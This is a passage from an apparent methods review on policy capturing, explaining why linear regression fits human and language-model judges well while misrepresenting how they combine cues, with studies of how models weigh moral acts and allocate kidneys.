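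The prediction claim is true here, but the intervention claim is false because the equation gets the effect of intent wrong. It predicts that raising intent from 1 to 5 always adds 12 points. The same change actually adds 4 points for a scratch (harm 1) and 20 for a wrecked car (harm 5).

The errors are also largest where they matter most. The equation is exactly right for the nine stories in which harm or intent is 3, while the four corners of the table account for 64 of the 100 units of squared error. Two of those corners are the car wrecked purely by accident and the scratch that someone planned for weeks. The judge rates both at 5, but the equation predicts 9. A researcher would choose these two stories to test whether a judge cares more about outcomes or intentions, but R² pools the four corners with 21 easier stories.

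A narrower set of stories makes the fit even better. If harm and intent run only from 3 to 5, the best weighted sum is 4 × harm + 4 × intent − 16, and its R² is 0.98. A researcher with only those nine stories would have little reason to suspect that the judge multiplies the two. But for an accidental scratch, the same equation predicts −8, while the judge rates it 1.

Trying a nonlinear equation doesn't necessarily help. A researcher who suspects that the judge uses only the higher cue might fit an equation with just that number. On the full grid, that equation has an R² of 0.45, half that of the weighted sum. The judge actually multiplies the cues, but the researcher could easily conclude from this comparison that the judge adds them. Hoffman may have made the same mistake with Psychologist D.

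Suppose the researcher tries harm × intent and gets an R² of 1. The equation predicts the effect of every change in the cues, so the intervention claim is true. The process claim could still be false, because a judge who added the logarithms of harm and intent and then converted the total back would give exactly the same ratings.

### Why a weighted sum fits so many judges

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, attributed the success of linear equations mainly to the situations in which researchers had used them. In most of those situations, an increase in a cue shifts the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues. For example, students with higher scores on one test tend to do better whatever their other scores are, and more harm makes an act worse whatever the intent. Dawes called such relationships *conditionally monotone*.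 Computer simulations by Dawes and Len Rorer showed that a weighted sum approximates many nonlinear rules of this kind well.

A 1961 laboratory experiment, which Dawes used as an example, shows how closely a simple sum can approximate a rule in which the cues interact. The experimenters gave each ellipse in a set a value equal to (size × eccentricity) + (eccentricity × grayness) + (size × grayness), so the effect of each cue depended on the other two. Yet adding the three cues with equal weights gave a correlation of .97 with the true values.

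The linear approximation fails when a cue can either raise or lower approval, depending on the other cue. Imagine a judge who approves when good people prosper and bad people suffer. The judge multiplies how much an act helps or hurts someone, from −2 to 2, by how good or bad that person is, also from −2 to 2. Over all 25 combinations, the judge disapproves of helping someone as often as the judge approves of it. Regression gives both cues a weight of 0, and R² is 0. The only difference from the judge of the car stories, who also multiplies, is that the numbers can be negative.

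Random variation in the judgments also makes a better rule harder to distinguish from the weighted sum, while leaving the relative weights about the same. If the multiplying judge's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the R² of the weighted sum falls from 0.90 to about 0.55, and the R² of the true rule from 1 to about 0.62. The gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06 and could easily disappear in a small sample.

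Errors in the cue ratings can make a judge with strict thresholds look like one who adds up weighted cues, as Frederic Lord showed and Dawes later demonstrated with Mark Gold. Suppose a judge condemns an act only if harm and intent are both at least 3. With perfect cue ratings, the condemned acts fill a rectangle in one corner of the grid. If a coder makes mistakes, some acts with a harm rating of 3 really have a harm of 2, so the chance of condemnation rises gradually with the rating instead of jumping at 3. The corner of the rectangle becomes rounded, and with enough error the boundary is nearly a straight line, which is what a weighted sum would produce.

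Finally, the weights can be quite wrong with little loss of fit, which decision researchers call a *flat maximum*. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which give the larger weight to different cues but have a correlation of .80 when the cues are uncorrelated. In the car stories, if a judge's true weights are 6 for harm and 4 for intent, an equation that weights the two equally can account for 96 percent of the variance in the judge's ratings. An equation with the weights reversed can still account for 85 percent.

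Regression would still find the right weights for this judge. But a high R² is poor evidence for those weights, since a judge with the opposite priorities would also have produced a high R². The evidence has to come from the design of the cases and the precision of the estimates.

### Equations that beat the judges they copy

A captured policy can be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each read the same 861 patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality test, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed they had to read the scores as a pattern. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For 86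 percent of the clinicians, the equation agreed better with the diagnoses than the clinician's own ratings did.

The gain was small. The average clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the average equation's predictions correlated .31. Goldberg attributed the gain to consistency, because an equation always gives the same patient the same rating, while a clinician's rating can change from day to day with boredom or tiredness.

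The lens model equation gives the size of each part:

advantage of the equation = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Rs, which averaged .77, is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the predictions of an equation fitted to those ratings. Re (.46) is the same measure for an equation fitted to the diagnoses. G (.68) is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and C (.08) is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and diagnoses that the equations leave unexplained. The first half of the formula, about .07, is what the equation fitted to the ratings gains by being consistent. The second half, about .05, is what it loses by leaving out everything that isn't a weighted sum.

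This loss is evidence against the process claim. The clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so if the part of their ratings that the weighted sum missed had been pure noise, it would not have correlated with the diagnoses. They were using information in the scores that their equations left out, and it helped slightly. Goldberg's results for the average of all 29 clinicians also support this conclusion. Averaging removes much of the inconsistency, and the averaged ratings did slightly better than the equation fitted to them (.35 against .33).

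Goldberg wrote that researchers had used regression, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine cues, while few disputed its power to predict their judgments.

Dawes at first argued, in 1971, that these equations work because they separate the judge's valid principles from the effects of headaches, fatigue and boredom, and a year later tested this by replacing the fitted weights with random ones. For each of five sets of predictions, a program constructed 10,000 equations whose weights had the right sign but were otherwise random. The table, from Dawes's 1979 paper, gives average correlations with the correct answers.

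| What the judges predicted | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

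Random weights did better than the judges' own fitted weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better in all five. Dawes wrote "I was wrong" in 1972, though he was still reluctant to give up the idea that an equation distills an expert's wisdom. An equation can therefore predict the world well without having captured the particular judge, because almost any sensible weights would succeed.

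The same pattern appears in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which combined results from 259 judgment tasks. On average, the fitted equations had a correlation of .80 with the judgments. The judges' accuracy averaged .55, and the equations' accuracy averaged .64. The average of C was only .05, which might be taken as evidence that judges hardly depart from weighted sums.

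It would be a mistake to conclude from a low average C that judges simply add up cues, partly because many experimental papers reported no value for C and Karelaia and Hogarth counted the missing values as 0. More importantly, C measures only departures from a linear model that also occur in the outcome. A judge who multiplies cues has a C of about 0 if the cues' effects on the outcome simply add up. C can't be calculated for moral judgments.

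### Nonlinear equations that do better

For decades, researchers who tried nonlinear equations on Meehl's data usually found no improvement, and many took this as a sign that the clinicians judged in a nearly linear way. Ganzach (1995), in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, argued that the earlier attempts failed because they lacked good nonlinear models, and found several that fitted the same judgments better than a weighted sum.

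These models add a term for *scatter*, the spread of a patient's scores around their average. For example, one patient might score 70 and 70 on two equally important tests, while another scores 90 and 50. A clinician who adds the scores rates both patients the same. A clinician who pays most attention to the highest score, the worst sign of illness, rates the second patient as more disturbed. Ganzach calls this a *disjunctive* rule, and it gives scatter a positive weight. Paying most attention to the lowest score gives scatter a negative weight.

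In *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, Ganzach (1997) fitted such a model to each of the 29 clinicians. The average R² was .58, and scatter contributed only .01 of it. But the weight of scatter was clearly different from zero for 25 of the 29. The average weight was positive, and it was larger for the 13 experienced psychologists (.162) than for the 16 trainees (.105). Ganzach suggests that clinical training teaches people to look for pathology.

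On other measures the two groups looked almost the same, with very similar weights for the individual scores and nearly equal accuracy (.285 and .281). A researcher who stopped at the weighted sum would have missed the difference, which lay in one percent of the variance, and concluded that training did not affect how these clinicians judged.

A third analysis in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) used separate scatter terms for the psychotic and the neurotic scales to predict the patients' actual diagnoses. Adding these terms to the best linear equation raised its correlation with the diagnoses from .44 to .46 in one set of patients and from .41 to .45 in another. Clinicians who gave more weight to scatter among the psychotic scales also tended to be accurate where their judgments departed from a weighted sum. So scatter probably explains much of what Goldberg's equations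 left out. Using scatter also makes clinical sense, because at the time a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis.

Ganzach's results are strong evidence that the clinicians did not simply add up the scores, but weaker evidence for what they did instead. A clinician might treat each score separately but on a curved scale, so that going from 70 to 90 matters more than going from 50 to 70. If the clinician squares the scores before adding them, the patient with 70 and 70 gets 9,800 and the patient with 90 and 50 gets 10,600. The patient with scattered scores is again rated worse, although the clinician never compares one score with another. Ganzach considers this explanation but prefers the disjunctive rule because it is simpler and more consistent with other findings. Those are sensible reasons, but they do not come from the fit. The disjunctive equation fits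 better than the weighted sum, but its fit alone still does not show how the clinicians decided.

### A coarser description of the same process

Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz (1979) argued that a regression equation and a step-by-step account of a judge's thinking can describe the same process at different levels of detail. They defended regression on this basis, without claiming that judges do sums in their heads. Hogarth and Karelaia rely on this argument in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (2006) when they model people "as if" they used a linear formula, since many different processes can produce results that agree with such a formula.

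The car stories show what is right about this defence. One judge might start at 20 for an accidental scratch, add 6 points for each further level of damage, and then add 4 for each further level of intent. Another might consider intent first. A third might recall a similar story and adjust its rating for the differences. If they are consistent, all three can give ratings equal to 10 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent. The equation omits the judges' steps, but it would be odd to call it false for that reason, because it correctly describes a trade-off in all three judges' ratings, where three points of intent make up for two points of harm.

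That defense does not apply to the equation for the multiplying judge. With its equal weights, one extra point of intent always makes up for one point less of harm. For this judge, however, raising intent from 1 to 2 in the story of the accidentally wrecked car would make up for a fall in harm from 5 to 2.5. So the equation is wrong even at the coarse level, and its R² of 0.90 does not reveal the error. Einhorn and colleagues' argument establishes that a weighted sum can be a true description of a judge who never computes one. Whether a particular weighted sum is such a description depends on whether it correctly represents how much of one cue makes up for a loss in another, and a researcher can find that out only by changing the cues separately and together.

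Hogarth and Karelaia also give reasons to doubt that people trade cues off in this way. With more than about three cues, people have difficulty applying a linear rule and turn to shortcuts, such as choosing by the most informative cue that distinguishes the options. A language model may not share these limits, but the shortcuts are hard to detect from choices alone. When Hogarth and Karelaia compared several sensible rules for picking the better of two options, the rules led to different choices in only 8 to 30 percent of the cases they examined.

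A claim about how a judge decides therefore needs evidence other than a close fit. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, propose that a process model must specify how the judge transforms information, and must make predictions about that process as well as the final behavior. An ordinary captured policy predicts only the final judgment. A researcher who believes that a judge starts from the harm and then adjusts for intent could predict that the judge first forms a provisional verdict based on harm alone, and look for that verdict before the judge takes intent into account.

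## Do language models add up moral considerations?

Recent language models come close to adding up the good and bad things a person has done, but they give extra weight to extreme acts. Some older models based a choice on a single attribute, regardless of the others. A captured policy can fit well without revealing either departure from adding, because a weighted sum predicts most verdicts under most *combination rules*, the rules judges use to combine cues. To find out which rule a judge uses, researchers need cases where the rules predict different verdicts.

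### What the rules predict

Suppose a judge gives every act a moral value: 8 for rescuing a stranger from a fire, 3 for returning a wallet, 3 for giving away a sandwich and −2 for telling a small lie. The table shows how four rules would rate four people.

| Rule | Rescue and lie | Wallet and sandwich | Rescue only | Rescue and wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Averaging | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
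| Averaging, with the more extreme act counted twice | 4.7 | 3 | 8 | 6.3 |
| The worst act decides | −2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The first two people tie under both adding and averaging. The rescuer who lied ranks ahead if extreme acts get extra weight, and behind if only the worst act counts. The last two columns distinguish adding from averaging, because returning a wallet raises the rescuer's total but lowers the average.

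Most pairs of people would not help distinguish between the rules in the table, because under every rule, someone who rescues strangers and returns wallets ranks above someone who lies and steals. A large random sample of cases can therefore produce a high correlation for all the rules.

### When the wrong rule correlates better

In the early 1970s, some researchers tried to identify a judge's rule by fitting two equations and seeing which one correlated better with the judgments. In one comparison, a multiplicative equation did better than a weighted sum for 32 of 37 people who ranked jobs. In another, the weighted sum did better for all 29 clinicians in Meehl's data. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, used two invented sets of ratings to show that the wrong equation can correlate better even when the ratings contain no errors.

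In the first set, the judge's ratings follow the rule 30 + (x − 6) × (4 − y), where x runs from 1 to 8 and y from 1 to 3. Although this rule multiplies, a weighted sum correlated .930 with the ratings, while the usual multiplicative equation correlated only .899. The multiplicative equation fit less well because it multiplies the raw values of x and y, whereas the judge first subtracts 6 from x and subtracts y from 4.

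In the second set, both cues take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling of either cue adds one point to the rating, so the judge adds the two cues' effects. But the multiplicative equation had a correlation of .998, compared with .933 for the weighted sum, because it uses logarithms, which turn each doubling into an equal step.

A better test is whether one cue has the same effect at every level of the other. In the first set, raising x from 1 to 8 adds 21 points when y is 1 but only 7 when y is 3. In the second set, raising one cue from 1 to 16 always adds 4 points. If a researcher plots the ratings against one cue, with a separate line for each level of the other, the lines will be parallel if the judge adds the cues. The test works even if the researcher has given the cues the wrong numerical values, because the ratings show how much each step adds. It requires ratings of all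 the combinations, which are easy to collect from a language model.

### How people combine wrongs

Birnbaum (1972) had already applied this test to moral judgment in *Morality Judgments*, which asked 100 students how wrong it would be to do both of two things, such as pocketing a tip left for a waitress and poisoning a neighbor's dog. The 25 pairs combined five first acts with five second acts. Another group had rated each act separately, and a weighted sum of those ratings correlated .938 with the ratings of the pairs. In a second experiment, with 38 students and 64 pairs, the correlation was .952. On their own, these correlations would suggest that people add, or average, the wrongness of the two acts.

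The lines were not parallel. When one act was very bad, it mattered less how bad the other one was, and 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern. The rating of a pair was closer to the rating of the worse act than an average would be. The pattern remained when Birnbaum dropped the two worst acts, and it appeared again in the second experiment, which had more room at the "seriously wrong" end of the scale. This suggests that the pattern did not arise just because students ran out of room at that end. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992), in *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, likewise report that uneven use of the rating scale does not explain similar results for adjectives that describe a person.

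Adding a term for the distance between the two acts cut the squared error by more than half. Birnbaum could not be certain why the term helped. Serious acts might carry more weight because they call for punishment. Or people might have a precise idea of how bad it is to poison a dog and a vague idea of how bad it is to cheat at solitaire, and settle on a verdict compatible with both.

Some people also give extra weight to bad information when they judge intentions and consequences together. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, asked people to judge someone who either followed or broke a moral norm, with good or bad results. An average with unequal weights described the judgments of two groups of idealistic people, who gave little credit for following the norm if the consequences were extremely bad.

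Averaging also has an awkward consequence for captured policies, which Birnbaum (1976), in *Intuitive Numerical Prediction*, demonstrated with numbers instead of moral acts. Fifty-three students learned to predict a quantity from single cues, some more reliable than others, and then had to predict it from pairs. Their predictions fitted an average in which the share of the first cue is:

w₁ / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

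Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two cues, and w₀ is the weight of the judge's initial impression. With w₀ set to 1, Birnbaum estimated a weight of 1.64 for a weak cue and 5.21 for a strong one. A weak cue therefore has 62 percent of the total weight on its own, 38 percent beside another weak cue and 21 percent beside a strong one. Linear equations fitted the predictions from pairs of cues closely, with correlations of about .98, but the coefficient of the same weak cue was .064 in one equation and .035 in the other. If a language model averages, the weight that a researcher finds for intent will depend on what else the stories mention, and weights from two studies with different cues are not comparable.

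### Moral Composition Arena

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models with Moral Composition Arena, in which a model picks the morally better of two people, first with one act each and then with two. Of the 229 acts, 149 came from published studies, and the researchers added 80 more extreme ones. The ten models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The Elo method turns the choices into ratings. Every act starts at 1,000 points. Before each comparison, a formula gives the first act's expected chance of winning:

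chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((other act's rating − own rating) / 400))

The winner then gains 32 points times its chance of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. If both acts are rated 1,000, the winner gains 16. An act rated 1,200 has a 76 percent chance of beating one rated 1,000, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

To choose acts of known strength for the second round, the researchers had a language model label all 229 acts from −2 (an extreme wrong) to 2 (an extreme virtue). Its labels matched the median of three human annotators for 207 acts. The researchers then drew one act at each of the four non-neutral levels from each of five moral areas: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Pairing these 20 acts across areas gives 160 *profiles*, each a person with two acts. Every model made 1,200 choices between profiles, and the profiles received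 their own Elo ratings. The two rounds contain 29,134 choices in total.

If a model adds up moral considerations, the sum of its two act ratings should predict its profile rating. On average, the sums explained 73 percent of the variance in profile ratings, ranging from 56 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 percent for Qwen3.5-Flash. Taken alone, this result suggests that the models add, with some noise.

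Two groups of profiles had almost the same average sum, 2,119 and 2,120, so a judge who adds moral considerations should rate them about equally. Each person in the first group has one extreme virtue and one minor wrong, such as someone who pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car but also had drinks during work hours without the boss knowing. Each person in the second group has two minor virtues, such as giving a homeless person a sandwich and enforcing a rule. All ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 24.5 to 43.

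The 35-point advantage is modest, corresponding under the Elo formula to winning about 55 percent of comparisons. This is a rough estimate because each profile took part in only 15 comparisons. The agreement among the models is more impressive than the size of the effect.

A limit of the Elo method is unlikely to explain this result. An act that wins every comparison may be far better than its rating indicates, and the rating would then understate how much the act contributes to a profile. But when the researchers removed the profiles with acts that had won or lost every time, the advantage rose to 43 points. It was 40 points when they compared only profiles whose sums were within 20 points of each other, and 35 when they allowed a curved relationship between sums and profile ratings.

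One of the virtues classed as minor, volunteering to treat patients in isolation wards during a deadly epidemic, is not minor, and it appears in four of the ten profiles in the second group. If extreme virtues do get extra weight, including it there made the measured advantage too small. A more serious limitation is that the first group contains only five extreme virtues and five minor wrongs. The interval around the 35 points covers only randomness in the models' choices, and a different set of acts might give a different figure.

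The contrast also doesn't show which of the two acts changed in importance. The rescuer would come out ahead if the models gave a rescue more credit when it was combined with the other act, or if they stopped counting drinks at work against someone who had also carried out a rescue.

### What the simulated judge can settle

Profile ratings also rose more slowly than the sums, by an average of 0.86 points for each extra point in the sum. After Zhang and colleagues used their simulated adding judge to correct for distortion from the Elo procedure, the average slope was 0.89, and every model's slope was below 1.

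Every profile has two acts, so a simulated judge that averaged would make the same choices and get the same slope as one that added. This result is therefore not evidence of averaging. The simulated judge was also perfectly consistent, and real models are not, so part of the remaining shortfall could come from inconsistency, which makes act ratings less precise and flattens the slope. The researchers acknowledge that their design does not separate adding from averaging, which would require profiles with different numbers of acts.

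### Twenty-five people on ten comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also gave 25 people ten of the profile comparisons. In five of them, one profile had a much higher sum, for example two extreme virtues against two minor ones. Participants chose the profile that the models rated higher in 91 percent of these choices. The other five compared a profile with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong to one with two minor virtues. Participants agreed with the models in only 62 percent of these choices, with an interval from 49 to 76 percent, which includes 50 percent.

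People and models agree on the easy comparisons, but people are divided on the hard ones. The study can't show whether people also give extra weight to extreme virtues, because the participants never rated the acts separately and the sums may not have been equal for them. Someone who chose the rescuer may have valued the rescue more highly than the models rated it, and then added up the values.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more uniform than people because all ten favored the same profile in each of the five hard comparisons. This comparison is uneven because each model's preference came from ratings based on many choices, which smooth out inconsistency, while each participant answered once. Earlier research still gives some reason to expect a real difference. In a 1974 experiment by Riskey and Birnbaum, which Zhang and colleagues cite, a person's worst deed dominated the overall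 judgment and good deeds only partly made up for it. Someone who judges this way would tend to rate the rescuer lower for the minor wrong.

### When one attribute decides

A judge can also decide without trading one cue off against another. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These eight kinds of patient form 28 possible pairs. The researchers ran each model through the pairs 30 times and compared its choices with those of 289 people.

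DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always favored the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favored the one who rarely drank. The human respondents generally put age first too, but they could favor an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' behavior to a *lexicographic* rule, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

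A linear equation would have perfectly predicted the choices of a judge who looks first at age, then at drinking, then at health. The equation could give a patient 4 points for being young, 2 for rarely drinking and 1 for being healthy. An old patient can score at most 3, so a young one always scores higher. The researcher would report a large weight on age without learning whether anything could outweigh it.

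The kidney experiment also leaves that question open, because its only age gap was 40 years. A model that always favors the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old might be following a strict rule of choosing the younger patient, or it might weigh age against health and treat 40 years as a large difference. Researchers could distinguish the two by having the model choose between a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer and a healthy 31-year-old who rarely drinks, since a model following the strict rule would still choose the 30-year-old.

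Another experiment in the same study hints more strongly at a strict order. When two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred the one with more dependents, as most people did. When the patients also differed in age or drinking, these models no longer followed the human majority. This would be expected if the models used dependents mainly to break ties. A linear fit would have given dependents a small positive weight, which suggests that they slightly influence every choice rather than decide a few.

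The contrast with flexible human judges is uncertain because the human pattern combines the choices of many people. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 decide by age, 30 by drinking and 25 by health, and that the last two groups use age to break ties. If two patients are equally healthy, 70 people prefer a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker. But if the young heavy drinker has also had cancer and the old patient has not, 55 prefer the old patient. The group seems to weigh age against drinking and health, even though no individual in it makes that trade-off.

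### Whether there is a ranking at all

If a judge adds up considerations and chooses the worse total, its choices must be *transitive*, which researchers can test without knowing any of the weights. For example, a judge that finds betrayal worse than disobedience and disobedience worse than desecration must also find betrayal worse than desecration. If it instead finds desecration worse than betrayal, the three choices form a circle, and no set of numbers for the three violations can reproduce them. The Elo method would still give each violation a rating. If the circle were perfectly balanced, the ratings would be about equal, and the judge would look indifferent even though it had a firm preference in every pair.

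Wasson and colleagues looked for such circles in their models' choices between moral violations. Each combination of model, severity and presentation order gave one set of choices, 60 in all, and each set covered the 21 possible pairs of seven principles. They applied three standards:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, some single ranking agreed with the model's preference in every pair, even if the preference was as weak as 51 to 49.
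- In 8 sets, the model followed a single ranking with at least 90 percent probability in every pair. Six of these sets came from GPT-5.2.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities could have come from a judge who switches among several rankings.

A model can meet the first standard but fail the third. Suppose it always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half of the time. It meets the first standard because no majority of its choices goes against the ranking A, B, C. It fails the third because a judge who switched among rankings would always pick A over B and B over C only if every ranking had A above B and B above C, and that judge would then always pick A over C.

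This third result matters most for captured policies. Logistic regression with one score for each violation assumes a judge of this switching kind, whose scores vary randomly from one choice to the next. In 47 of the 60 sets, no such equation could reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. It would still have produced seven scores, perhaps with a good fit, and the researcher would have had no warning. The count does not show how far off the equation would have been, because it treats small and large errors alike.

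These models' choices were quite orderly, at least within one set of stories, although Wasson and colleagues stress how weak and unstable the rankings were. If a model had chosen at random in each of the 21 pairs, its choices would have formed a ranking only about once in 400 sets, far below the observed rate of 60 percent.

People seem to do better than the models. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which inspired the design, all 28 participants met the first and third standards, though they fit poorly with the stricter requirement of following one ranking with few errors. But the comparison favors people, because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers, using a statistical test that allows for small deviations that could be due to chance. Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, so a preference of 49 percent counted as a failure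 where the ranking required at least 50.

A circle also does not necessarily mean that a model fails to weigh moral considerations. Suppose a model adds them up correctly but gives a small bonus to whichever violation comes first in the prompt. If three violations are about equally bad, and A comes before B, B before C and C before A, the bonus alone creates a circle. In these results, reversing the presentation order changed whether a ranking existed in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

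Where a ranking did exist, it may have reflected how severe the stories were rather than which principles they violated. Physical harm was the worst or second-worst violation in 28 of the 36 rankings, but human raters had also judged the stories about physical harm more severe than those about disloyalty at every level. A model that responded only to severity would therefore tend to rank physical harm above disloyalty.

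## What happens to the weights when moral cues go together?

Physical harm and severity overlap in Wasson and colleagues' stories, which is typical of moral cases. People who mean to hurt someone usually do more damage than people who do it by accident, and serious harms tend to have more victims and break more rules. Researchers call this tendency of cues to rise and fall together *cue intercorrelation*. It has little effect on the accuracy of a captured policy's predictions, but it can make the individual weights unreliable or misleading.

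Some cues are harder to separate than others. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, people's ratings of harm to others, illegality and violation of social norms were so closely related that the researchers grouped them under a single factor. Intention formed a separate factor. In everyday dilemmas, harm may therefore be easier to separate from intent than from illegality.

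Suppose a researcher has only five of the 25 car stories, the ones in which harm and intent have the same rating. The judge's rule is still 10 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent, so the stories get ratings of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The equation 10 + 10 × harm fits these ratings perfectly. So does 10 + 10 × intent, or any other version in which the two weights add up to 10. The researcher knows that a story one step worse on both cues gets 10 more points, but can't tell how many of those points come from each cue.

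How cases are selected can also create a correlation. Suppose a court hears only those of the 25 stories in which harm and intent add up to at least 6. Harm and intent are uncorrelated in the full set, but their correlation is −0.5 in the 15 stories the court hears, because it hears a case with little harm only if the intent was bad.

### A large weight for a cue the judge never saw

Hoffman worked through an example in which one cue has a correlation of .400 with the judgments, another has a correlation of 0, and the two cues have a correlation of .707 with each other. With two cues on a common scale, regression calculates the weight of the first as:

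weight = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two cues with the judgments, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the cues. The first cue's weight is .400 / .5, or .800. For the second cue, r₁ and r₂ swap places, and the weight is (0 − .400 × .707) / .5, or −.566. Hoffman pointed out that the second cue would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it.

This could happen if a judge read written descriptions of assaults, and the coder who rated the harm read the same descriptions but also saw photographs. Suppose half of the variance in the coder's ratings comes from how gruesome the photographs are. The gruesomeness is unrelated to the harm described in the text, so it is uncorrelated with the judge's verdicts. But subtracting it from the coder's ratings leaves a better measure of what the judge read, so the regression gives it a negative weight. A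 researcher could easily misread the −.566 as leniency toward gruesome assaults.

Statisticians call such a cue a *suppressor*. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) examined popular methods for explaining AI systems' decisions and found that most of them also gave some importance to a suppressor. Replacing the regression weights with a more modern measure therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

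### Hoffman's relative weights

Hoffman's solution was to multiply each cue's weight by its correlation with the judgments and divide by R²:

relative weight = weight × correlation / R²

The relative weights always add up to 1. In the example R² is .32, so the first cue gets .800 × .400 / .32, which is 1, and the photographs get −.566 × 0 / .32, which is 0, as they should.

Hoffman also considered a judge who estimates people's intelligence from their high school rating and ignores their father's IQ, although the two cues are correlated. If the equation includes an accurately recorded high school rating, the father's IQ gets a regression weight of 0 and therefore a relative weight of 0. Hoffman concluded that relative weights give "meaningful descriptions of the process of judgment", without the spurious effects of ordinary regression weights, and thought this would not be difficult to prove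 in general.

No such proof is possible, because the same three correlations can come from a judge who does use the second cue. Suppose the cases are fights in which harm and provocation have a correlation of .707, because people do more harm when they have been provoked more. A judge condemns harm but makes allowances for provocation, with weights of .800 and −.566. The correlation between provocation and the judgments is then −.566 + .800 × .707 = 0, because the allowance exactly offsets the greater harm that goes with provocation. Hoffman's formula again gives 1 for the first cue and 0 for the second. But this judge would be more lenient if someone rewrote a story to make the provocation worse. The judge of the assaults would not react to different photographs, so no formula that uses only the three correlations can be right about both judges.

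Later critics focused instead on the fact that relative weights can be negative. If the second cue's correlation with the judgments were .100 instead of 0, the relative weights would be 1.16 and −0.16, and it is hard to say what it means for a cue to explain minus 16 percent of the variance. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) calls this a severe defect and notes that most authors discourage the measure. The statistician John Pratt defended the measure in 1987 by deriving it from a set of general criteria. In practice, negative values may not come up. *Investigating the 'old boy network' using latent space models* (2021) found that Hoffman's measure nearly agreed with a more widely accepted one in its data. For policy capturing, though, provocation's relative weight of zero is a worse fault than a negative one, because it looks like a sensible result.

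### Good predictions from unstable weights

Even when correlations are less than perfect, they make weights less precise. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, explain this with the *variance inflation factor*, the number by which a cue's correlations with the other cues multiply the variance of its estimated weight:

variance inflation = 1 / (1 − R²)

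In this formula, R² measures how well the other cues predict a given cue. If two cues correlate at .9, the factor is 1 / (1 − .81), or 5.26. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated weight and the true one, is multiplied by the square root of this factor, about 2.3.

Suppose a judge's true weights are 1 point per standard deviation of harm and 0.5 points per standard deviation of intent, and the ratings vary around this rule with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 cases and uncorrelated cues, the standard error of each weight is 0.2, so an estimate of 0.5 for intent would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. If the cues have a correlation of .9, the standard error rises to 0.46 and the interval runs from −0.4 to 1.4, so the researcher can't be sure that this judge condemns planned acts more than accidents. Two judges with identical policies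 could easily get quite different estimated weights.

The sum of the two weights remains precise, with a standard error of about 0.2, because a sample that overstates the weight of harm usually understates the weight of intent. The predictions lose little accuracy for the same reason. An equation that weights harm and intent equally would explain 95 percent of the variance in the ratings of a judge who used only harm, compared with 50 percent if the cues were uncorrelated.

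With a language model, a researcher can often make up for the lost precision by collecting about five times as many cases, which would be impractical with a bail judge. But weights can be hard to interpret even in a large sample. Sharma and colleagues predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features, with 200 cases per feature. The equation did almost as well on new materials (R² of .735) as on those used for fitting (.738). Yet two nearly identical features, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass, had weights of opposite signs, although both correlated with the temperature in the same direction. Opposite signs like these are a good reason to distrust the weights in physics, but they are less conclusive for moral judgments, because a judge can actually weigh two correlated cues in opposite directions, as with harm and provocation.

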